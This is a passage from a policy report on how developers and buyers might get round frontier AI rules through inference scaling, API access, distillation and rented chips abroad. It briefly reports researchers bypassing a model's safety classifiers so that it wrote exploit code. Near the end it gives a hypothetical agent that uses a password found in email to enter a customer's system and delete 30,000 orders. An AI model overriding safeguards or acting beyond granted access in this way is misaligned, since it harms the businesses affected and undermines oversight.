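The last row comes from an earlier version of Ord's report, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Its rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute.

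These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Ord relies on a 2023 study by Villalobos and David Atkinson for Epoch AI, and so do Pistillo and Villalobos. The two experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot date from 2022 and 2024. Both involve picking the best of many samples, whereas newer models learn to reason at length during training, so the rates may be out of date. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that the rate could differ between tasks.

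Work from 2026 supports the idea that inference compute can replace training compute, but doesn't settle the rate of exchange. *The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, cites research in which smaller models with extended reasoning beat models 14 times their size. The saving in training compute is 14-fold if both models were trained on the same amount of text, and about 200-fold if the text grew in proportion to the model. A hundredfold saving falls within that range, but the poster doesn't report how much extra inference the smaller models used.

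The poster's other example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly a third of the European threshold. This shows that a model below the threshold could match a leading one, but it is little evidence of how much inference compute is needed to replace a given amount of training compute, because o1 also reasons at length and R1's training included methods that improved its reasoning.

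*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that training and inference compute trade off at a single rate. It uses a simplified mathematical model, not a language model, to analyse how to split a fixed budget between training and repeated attempts. As long as further training makes each additional attempt more productive, the best split puts more into training than a fixed exchange rate would suggest.

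Training and inference can reinforce each other. Suppose a larger model raises the chance of success at each attempt from 1% to 2%. That is a gain of only one percentage point on a single attempt, but over 50 attempts the chance of at least one success rises from 39% to 64%. Extra inference lets smaller models catch up with earlier large ones, but a developer that can pay for both more training and more inference will probably still have the most capable system.

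### When the exchange pays

A developer that replaces training compute with inference compute saves money once but pays more for every answer. As an illustration, suppose Harrow, the invented developer, can train either of two models on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio researchers often treat as the most efficient use of training compute. Training compute is then 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters), or 120 × parameters².

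| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Parameters | 913 billion | 91 billion |
| Normal 1,000-token answer | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Answer with 100 times normal inference | Not needed | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Answer with 1,000 times normal inference | Not needed | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Training the smaller model takes 9.9 × 10²⁵ fewer FLOP. If it needs 100 times its normal inference compute to match the larger model, each answer takes about 1.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP more than the larger model's, and the extra inference cancels out the training savings after about 6 billion answers. At 1,000 times, this happens after about 550 million answers.

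A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach the first total in six days and the second in 13 hours. In practice the smaller model might do worse, since chips often achieve a lower share of their peak speed in inference than in training. If it used its thousandfold increase on a single chain of a million tokens, attention would probably take more compute than all the other operations combined. Customers would also wait longer, and Ord points out that using a hundred times as much inference compute per task lets the same chips handle only 1% as many tasks.

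A company with a mass-market product therefore has a commercial reason to train more heavily instead, so that each answer costs less. In a simulation by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, the most efficient plan used more than 20 training tokens per parameter once they accounted for inference.

The threshold changes this calculation only a little. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP of training costs about $7 million. At that price, the smaller model saves about $69 million in training. If staying below the threshold also saved $20 million in compliance costs, the break-even point would rise from 6 billion answers to about 7.8 billion, or from 550 million to about 710 million. The choice of the smaller model would be arbitrage only for a developer that expected between 6 billion and 7.8 billion answers, because one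 that expected fewer would choose it without any rule and one that expected more would choose the larger model despite the rule.

Heavy use of inference is much more affordable for someone who needs only a few answers. At the same price per operation, an answer from the smaller model costs about 13 cents when it uses 1,000 times its normal inference compute. Ten thousand answers would cost about $1,300, which is trivial for a drug company working on one valuable problem or a criminal group looking for flaws in a bank's software. Ord warns that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon also needs high performance on only a few tasks, so inference scaling increases the number of models that might be good enough. The danger is probably greater for cyberattacks, because an attacker can test an attack on a computer, while checking a recipe for a pathogen takes a laboratory.

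Pistillo and Villalobos think the cost of inference may make this a smaller problem than they feared. Ord names no developer that chose inference over training to escape a rule. He attributes the shift to developers running short of high-quality training text and getting disappointing returns from larger runs.

### Inference at deployment and during training

So far the extra inference has taken place at deployment, when the system answers a user. Ord distinguishes this from inference during training, in which a developer runs a model at length and then trains a model on the output. The improvement in abilities is then stored in the weights, so later users benefit without anyone repeating the computation.

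Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. The network suggested promising moves, and a search program ran it thousands of times to look further ahead, which produced much stronger play. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle through 29 million games over 40 days. With search, the final system had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The network alone reached 3,055, the level of a professional.

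Ord doesn't know whether the same cycle would work as well for language models, and notes that no laboratory had yet shown that it did. Less ambitious versions are common, such as reinforcement learning in which a model generates many attempts and learns from the ones that scored well. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite one project, with a 32-billion-parameter model, that used about four times as much compute on generating attempts as on training. A regulator that counted only the operations that updated the weights would miss about 80% of that project's compute.

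Ord expects inference during training to count towards the European threshold. Erben and colleagues agree that it should count when it is part of the training process, but they would exclude compute used to generate synthetic training data. A developer may generate 100 samples and keep one, reuse the data for several models, or buy it from a company that doesn't disclose its compute. The Commission's guidelines, as described earlier, count the compute used to generate synthetic data when that data is private.

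A total that includes such inference is also harder for outsiders to check. A cloud provider can now tell training from inference by the pattern of activity on its chips, but Ansari expects the two to become harder to separate. If most of a reinforcement learning run consists of generating attempts, the run may look much like running a model for customers.

Training compute totals don't include inference at deployment, which happens after the developer has added up the total. Often a customer decides how much inference to use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the AI Act's threshold may miss reasoning models unless regulators interpret "cumulative" training compute quite broadly. Erben and colleagues interpret it more narrowly, excluding downstream inference from a threshold aimed at developers.

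In the February 2025 version, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. By October he said only that it complicated them, because the models with the most training also benefit from extra inference and are still likely to be the most capable. He also noted that the EU's code of practice requires developers to take inference compute into account. A developer that follows the code therefore can't test a covered model only on quick answers and then sell it with a much larger reasoning budget. But that duty applies only to covered models, so it doesn't reach the model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

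### Proposals to count inference

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP used 1,000 times its normal inference compute, a regulator would multiply its training compute by 100 and treat it as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

This depends on what counts as normal. Pistillo and Villalobos set the baseline for such a model at about 10¹¹ FLOP per request, but at two operations per parameter, the model uses roughly that much on a single token. An ordinary 1,000-token answer would use about 1,000 times the baseline, so on a literal reading the rule would cover almost any chatbot of that size. A workable rule would need a normal length for each kind of task. It would also need different exchange rates for mathematics and coding, where they admit that the regulator might have to watch hundreds of much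 smaller models.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a single score instead:

**score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)**

Logarithms suit these diminishing returns to compute. The weights *a* and *b* determine how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute, but the paper gives no values for them. To show how much they matter, this example sets *a* to 1 and the limit to the score of Harrow's larger model when it gives a normal answer. The smaller model has a hundredth of the training compute, and its normal answer uses a tenth of the inference compute.

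| Value of *b* | Inference at which the smaller model reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times normal |
| 0.7 | About 7,200 times normal |
| 0.5 | 100,000 times normal |

All three values fall within the range of exchange rates that Ord reports. A law that used this score would have to set a single exchange rate, although the right one probably varies by task and changes as methods improve. The score also keeps rising with inference compute after real performance has levelled off, so it would overstate what some small models can do.

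The proposal also doesn't specify whether to count inference compute per task or across all tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use a similar quantity for the total compute spent on all tasks. Under that measure, a model's score would rise as it gained users, even if none of them got a better answer. Counting the compute spent on each task comes closer to measuring ability, but Harrow can't know that figure when it releases the model.

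Suppose Harrow sells the smaller model through its API. Tidewell, the invented bookkeeping firm, sends each invoice to the model once. A security company sends it the same piece of software 10,000 times and keeps any attempt that breaks into a test machine. The model would be below the limit for Tidewell but might be above it for the security company, and Harrow might learn this only months after release. If a rule counted each customer's inference, regulators would therefore lose the advance notice that training compute provides. Ord made a related objection in February 2025, that existing thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas this kind would regulate dangerous uses of them.

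Regulators could avoid this problem by basing the rule on what a model can do with heavy inference instead of how much inference its users will run. Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Harrow would know at release whether its model met that test, though Ord concedes that the rule would be more complicated and its boundary less clear.

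Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select for a single call, and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Harrow could do both before release. But a limit on each call doesn't limit the number of calls, so the security company could still make its 10,000 attempts and select among them with its own software. If Harrow published the weights, users could also remove the limit on each call.

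## Using a covered model through an API

A small company can use one of the world's most capable AI models without training anything. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells access to them through an API. Its product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens a customer sends and $40 per million the model writes. Tidewell, the invented bookkeeping firm, could have the model read two million tokens of invoices and email and write 100,000 tokens in reply for $20. The computation to train a model like Harrow-1 would cost about $13 million at the rate Erben and colleagues estimated.

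Buying access is rarely arbitrage, because Tidewell couldn't have trained such a model under any rules. But the duties stay with Harrow, the developer, which may know much less than Tidewell about how the model is used.

### What the provider keeps

An API customer never gets the weights, so Harrow keeps control of the model. It can log requests, close accounts, and tighten the safeguards overnight.

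Anthropic used several controls of this kind with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. When they block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits that this policy has a downside with customers.

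Logs can show that a customer asked for a program to scan a network, but not whose network the customer will scan or who else will get the program.

### Who knows the end user

What a developer knows about its users depends partly on how it sells the model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly, through marketplaces, and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google's platform offers both a version that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. Contracts differ, but the usual position is roughly this:

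| Route | Who holds the customer's account | What the developer is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The developer | The customer and its requests, but not the customer's own users |
| Cloud platform, service managed by the developer | The cloud company | The requests, and whatever the cloud company shares about the customer |
| Cloud platform, service managed by the cloud company | The cloud company | Possibly little more than total usage |
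| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller's account and the requests sent through it |

Even when Harrow sells access through its own API, it knows who Tidewell is but not which dental practice uses Tidewell's agent. If Tidewell buys access through a cloud platform, the platform is another company between Harrow and the practice's office manager, and only Tidewell knows who she is.

A model's developer knows least about how the model is used when unauthorised resellers sell access to it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, drawing on a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes vendors who sell developers in mainland China access to American models that are restricted there. Some reportedly charge as little as 10% of the normal price for Claude. The vendors operate in a legal grey area, but selling Claude to people Anthropic excludes would breach its terms even where no law forbids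 it.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

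Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A company that sells access over the internet usually knows a customer's payment details and approximate location, but neither shows the user's citizenship.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and some of Anthropic's own much weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it widely accepted that nobody can fully fix such bypasses, in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

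The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets Commerce tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but an order against every foreign national was unprecedented. It is also unclear how a concern about finding software flaws fits a power over weapons of mass destruction.

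On June 26, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also agreed to report security risks and malicious activity and to work with the government on release protocols. Commerce reserved the right to require licences again, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on July 1 and to the three cloud platforms soon after.

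For 18 days, then, the government regulated who could use a model through an API. A reported weakness in the safeguards triggered the order, and training compute played no part. The order could also have burdened customers who had never trained a model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool and agent that could send requests to Fable 5, because letting a foreign employee use one might count as an export. If Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans, Tidewell might have had to ask the dental practice which of its staff were citizens.

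The order named one developer, so customers who lost Fable 5 could buy access to a rival's model the same day. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws, the order shifted business to rivals without removing much of the danger. Customers who switched were not breaching a contract or engaging in arbitrage, because the order was meant to stop foreigners from using two models and left all the others available. A foreign national who knowingly kept using Fable 5 through someone else would have been helping to evade the order.

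### Sales to Chinese companies in Singapore

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both American companies confirmed this. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies with alleged links to China's military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

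The sales were lawful because the list restricts what the Defense Department can buy, as the Atlantic Council explains in an article on access to frontier models. Listing does not stop a company from buying American software. Export controls can, but they apply to particular buyers and places, and The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* notes that Singapore is not a restricted location. There was no general ban on selling advanced AI software to Chinese-owned companies.

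Chip sales work differently. In May 2026 guidance, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), confirmed that sellers need a licence for advanced chips if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023 and notes that it applies wherever the subsidiary is located. A company would need a licence to sell Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary a rack of Nvidia's best chips, but not to sell it answers from a model running on those chips.

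Since the law left the choice of customers largely to the sellers, each company wrote its own rules:

| | Where Chinese-owned companies may buy access | How the company justifies or enforces its rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some may buy it outside mainland China and Hong Kong | Sells only where it can monitor use and enforce safeguards |
| Google | Hong Kong and Singapore, among other places | Forbids customers to train models on its models' outputs |
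| Anthropic | Nowhere, including through foreign subsidiaries | Concedes that the ban is hard to enforce |

OpenAI told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", but the month before it had suspended API users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of training a model on its outputs. Google acknowledged that geographic limits are easy to get around. Anthropic had started closing routes around its own ban only the week before, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026).

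A Tencent subsidiary that buys model access from Google in Singapore breaks neither American export law nor Google's rules on location. If it used Claude, it would breach Anthropic's terms, though probably no law. It is harder to say whether the Singapore purchases were arbitrage. A subsidiary that uses a model to serve shoppers in Southeast Asia has an ordinary reason to buy it there. But buying access for engineers in Hangzhou, China, who can't open accounts themselves would resemble arbitrage, and might also breach OpenAI's terms.

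The Atlantic Council warns that a Chinese parent could legally route access through a Singapore subsidiary. The reported sales show that this was possible, but not that any of the three parents did it. The evidence is better for the spyware trade, which the Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project mapped from 1992 to 2024. The project found that vendors systematically set up foreign subsidiaries to get around restrictions such as export controls.

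### How answers become training data

A developer can also distill another company's model through its API. The developer writes questions that cover the skills it wants, collects the answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. If the answers show how the other company's model plans a task or uses software tools, the developer's model can learn to do the same.

Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers takes very little computation. At Fable 5.2's prices, a developer could collect 3.4 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 3.4 billion tokens, for $136,000 plus a smaller amount for the questions. Fine-tuning a 200-billion-parameter model on them would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/4,400 of the computation used to train Harrow-1. Adding that to the model's training total would almost never push the total over a threshold.

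By the same arithmetic, though, the answers amount to only 1/4,400 of the text Harrow-1 learned from. They can improve an already capable model, but they can't replace its original training.

The frontier AI laws don't automatically cover a "student" model trained on the outputs of another developer's "teacher" model, a process called distillation. If the teacher's provider allows distillation, a developer could lawfully use this gap, and doing so to avoid the training-compute threshold would be arbitrage. If the provider's terms forbid distillation, it is a breach of contract regardless of the student's training compute. Opening accounts under false identities to do it may also be fraud. Whether the distillation is lawful doesn't change the risk from the student, which may lack the teacher's safeguards.

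### The laboratories' accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Particle News' *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax Ran 24,000 Fake Accounts*. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
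|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, through about 25,000 accounts |

To support its February accusations, Anthropic cited matching internet addresses, data about the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. It also said the requests concentrated on Claude's most valuable skills, such as reasoning, coding and using tools. Providers are well placed to collect this kind of evidence, which can connect accounts to a company. But outsiders can't check it without the logs, and it doesn't directly show what the company did with the answers. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. Anthropic found no evidence that the Chinese government had directly coordinated the activity.

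The dispute grew after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a listing on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts a company's access to American technology.

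Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance, which it attributed to its own changes to the model's architecture, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures. It also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

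Several researchers doubted the White House's account, partly because of the dates. Fable 5 was publicly available from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1, which gave Moonshot about 18 days before it released K3. One expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) thought it was impossible to distill so much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

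These objections are strong against the claim that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, but weaker against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable 5's answers. 750 chips running at the speed the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 could do the fine-tuning in the earlier example in about three hours. Collecting the answers and testing the result would take longer, but 18 days might be enough.

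No official finding appears to have settled the matter. Schwartz reported in The Information that a BIS spokesperson had confirmed a formal investigation, but it concerned whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were gaining access to advanced American chips. Anthropic does not serve Chinese companies, so if Moonshot did use Fable 5, it breached Anthropic's terms whether or not it trained on the answers, but that breach would not be regulatory arbitrage.

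### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips can rent them in another country and train its own model. Until recently, American export rules largely permitted this. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

Chinese companies made use of the gap. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, by Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, cites public tender documents reviewed by Reuters, which show that state-linked organisations sought to use Amazon's and rival cloud services to access chips and AI services they could not otherwise get. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast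 Asian data centres. They said offshore training had increased steadily after April 2025, when the United States moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

This looks much more like arbitrage than the Singapore API sales do. The companies probably would have bought the chips if they could. They rented similar ones instead, and rented more after the rule tightened. The evidence comes from anonymous sources and gives no amounts, so it can't show how much of the lost training moved abroad. It also concerns export controls on chips, not the frontier AI laws.

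On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule to close much of this gap. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The limit for a single data centre or several linked ones is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators must investigate who owns or controls their customers, and those already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

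At the Commission's assumed speed, 750 H100s perform about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. In about 103 days, a company renting that many could reach the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3. In a year it could reach 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. So the limit would make it difficult to train a leading 2026 model, but not a model like DeepSeek-V3.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in those countries. After the rule took effect on November 19, renting below the limit could still be lawful arbitrage, but an operator that knowingly supplied more than the limit without the required licence would be evading the rule.

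American policy has been mixed, however. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 to Alibaba, but none had shipped.

### Export controls on the models themselves

The November rule limits access to computing power. It does not appear to stop Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary from buying answers from an American model.

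An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came closer to controlling models. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, and it included export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. Commerce never enforced it and formally rescinded it in the November rule. Even if it had stayed in force, its controls on weights might not have covered API customers, who never receive the weights.

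In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the *Remote Access Security Act*, which still needs the Senate's approval. It would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item that is under U.S. export jurisdiction and physically located elsewhere. Its supporters talk mainly about chips, but if Commerce put a frontier model on its control list, the definition could plausibly cover API access to that model.

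Lawmakers have also proposed chip provisions for the annual defence bill. One, from an updated version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to identify their customers to make money laundering harder. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers developing advanced AI. Ansari describes their proposal as treating cloud computing as a chokepoint, as money-laundering rules treat banks. In related work, Heim and other researchers suggested that compute providers could also keep records, verify customers' claims and help enforce rules.

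The November rule applies part of this idea to a narrow group of customers. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register does too. It allows certain chip sales to China only if the recipient strictly checks its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

Ansari expects such checks to be harder for model access. Someone training a large model is usually an identifiable company that reserves thousands of chips for weeks, while an API provider handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. Checking identity once for each account would be manageable, but the account holder may be a company like Tidewell, which has hundreds of customers of its own. The Atlantic Council therefore wants ownership disclosure throughout the chain of resellers and business customers. Disclosure would have shown any seller that the Singapore subsidiary belonged to Alibaba, but it would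 not have made the sale illegal, because checks can only enforce the rules on who may buy.

A thorough check costs Harrow about as much for a small customer as for a large one. If each check costs $30, that is trivial compared with the $200,000 a year that a large company spends, but more than the whole $20 bill in the opening example. Harrow could raise its prices for small customers or turn them away. Students, volunteer programmers and people without standard identity documents would be most likely to lose access.

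Exempting accounts that spend little would avoid much of this burden, but it would also let some misuse through. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged fewer than 1,200 exchanges each, so a check reserved for big spenders might have missed most of them. A compromise would be to require little from customers who want ordinary services and more from those who want the capabilities that worry regulators. Anthropic already does something similar by limiting Mythos 5 to approved organisations while selling Fable 5, with its stronger safeguards, to the public.

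Providing access to a model raises bigger privacy problems than renting out chips. A cloud provider that verifies a company's ownership learns who is renting its servers, while an API provider that checks identities and keeps requests can connect a named person to medical questions, legal problems or unpublished research. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring this kind of use is less developed than the technology. A rule based on nationality would require providers to collect even more information, as the June directive showed.

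Open-weight models limit what all these checks can achieve. Someone who fails Harrow's check, or doesn't want to take it, may be able to download a model and run it unmonitored. This option is more attractive the closer the open model comes to the closed one in capability. The Decoder reported that early assessments put Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released, level with Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8.

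Strict checks on access to Opus 4.8 would therefore have given some customers a reason to switch to a model of similar ability at about half the price. Checks on only the few models with no open-weight equivalent would drive away fewer customers and cover the abilities that are hardest to get elsewhere. These checks would need frequent revision, because each new open-weight release could match some of the abilities they cover.

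## Agents built by customers and agents run inside the developer

Identity checks determine who may send requests to a model, but the results of those requests depend heavily on the software that sends them. Frontier AI laws place almost no duties on the companies that write this software.

### How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. The scaffold makes it an agent by running it in a loop. When the dental practice's manager asks Tidewell's agent to pay the month's bills, the loop works roughly like this:

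1. The scaffold puts together a prompt with her request, Tidewell's standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one for searching email and one for preparing payments.
2. It sends the prompt to Harrow's model through the API.
3. The model replies. If it needs a tool, it names the tool and fills in the details, such as an invoice number.
4. The scaffold checks whether the practice allows that action. It then runs the tool, refuses, or asks a person.
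5. It adds the result to the record of the task and sends the longer record back to the model.

The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or spending.

The model only writes a payment request, and Tidewell's program sends the money from the practice's bank account. Tidewell and its customer therefore make most of the choices that determine what the agent can do, and none of those choices changes the model's weights or its training compute. A tool for running programs lets the agent test its own code. Permissions determine whether a mistake can cause a wrong payment or only put wrong text on a screen. Memory, usually a file or database that the scaffold reads at the start of a task, lets the agent resume a job days later or reuse a method that worked before.

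A scaffold can also make the same model more reliable. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the job. If errors are independent, the agent completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its jobs. Tidewell then adds a check in ordinary code, such as whether the accounts still balance, and makes the model redo any step that fails. If the check catches nine errors in ten, the agent completes about 90% of its jobs. The model does only about 1% more work, so very little of this gain comes from inference scaling.

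Some developers already expect scaffolds to affect dangerous abilities. Matteo Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached one of the company's warning thresholds, the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. But it considered it plausible that models with "highly effective scaffolding" were not very far from that threshold. Pistillo also describes AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. Google says the agent made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models inside AlphaEvolve. Google's account doesn't separate the scaffold's contribution from that of the models.

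Ansari claims that an agent's capability lies in the scaffold as much as in the model. This is probably true of only some tasks. A tool for running programs helps a model that writes nearly correct code, but it does little for one that can't write code.

In a hypothetical example from Caparelli Piochi, a company builds a cybersecurity agent on a model below the compute threshold. Tested alone with a normal reasoning budget, the model scores below the level that would count as dangerous. With tools for running code and searching the web, the agent can try something, read the result and try again, using information too new to be in its training data. Any developer that tests only the bare model will miss what such tools add, and Harrow can't test its model with every tool that customers will later attach.

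Caparelli Piochi adds that an agent's total inference compute can far exceed the model's training compute. That could be true of all the agent's users combined, but a single job uses only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. A single job would therefore never reach a compute threshold set at the scale of a training run, however dangerous the job was.

### Several models in one system

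Tidewell can also use different models for different steps, such as one to plan the work, a cheaper one to read the invoices, and a third, from another developer, to check the results. If each took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁶, as much as Harrow-2, but none would cross the American threshold, because the state laws count each model's training separately. Similarly, four models of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would total 1.6 × 10²⁵ without any crossing the European threshold.

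Under the AI Act, Tidewell may have built a "general-purpose AI system", one that can serve many purposes because it contains a general-purpose model. Connecting models doesn't make Tidewell the provider of a new model, and the Act has no compute threshold for systems as it does for models.

The total training compute of all the models in a system would be a poor basis for regulating it, because systems with the same total can differ widely in capability. Suppose each of three models solves 60% of a set of problems. If their failures are independent and the scaffold can recognise a correct answer, the system solves about 94%. If they all fail on the same problems, it still solves 60%. A regulator would have to test the finished system to tell these cases apart.

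Tidewell also has nothing to gain from staying below the threshold, because the frontier laws place no duties on it either way. It has a reason to mix models anyway, since cheap ones can handle the easy steps. A developer such as Harrow might have more to gain. It could train separate models for coding, biology and planning, each below the threshold, and sell them as one product. The European Commission treats whatever a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, but these models would come from separate runs. Developers usually train large models because one large model does the work better, and if that were true here, Harrow would lose money on the plan.

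### One agent, three companies

Suppose Tidewell builds an agent on Harrow-2 and sells it to Brill Freight, an invented haulage company, which connects the agent to its email and accounts. One of Brill's customers disputes a charge. The agent finds the password to the customer's warehouse system in an old email, logs in to check the delivery records, and deletes 30,000 orders that it mistakes for duplicates. Nobody is hurt, but the customer loses $6 million.

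| | What it can see | What it can control | Frontier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow (supplies the model) | The text of each request and reply | The model's training and refusals, and Tidewell's account | EU: reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. States: report only the gravest incidents |
| Tidewell (builds the agent) | Every step and tool the agent used, if it keeps records | Tools, memory, step limits and approvals | None |
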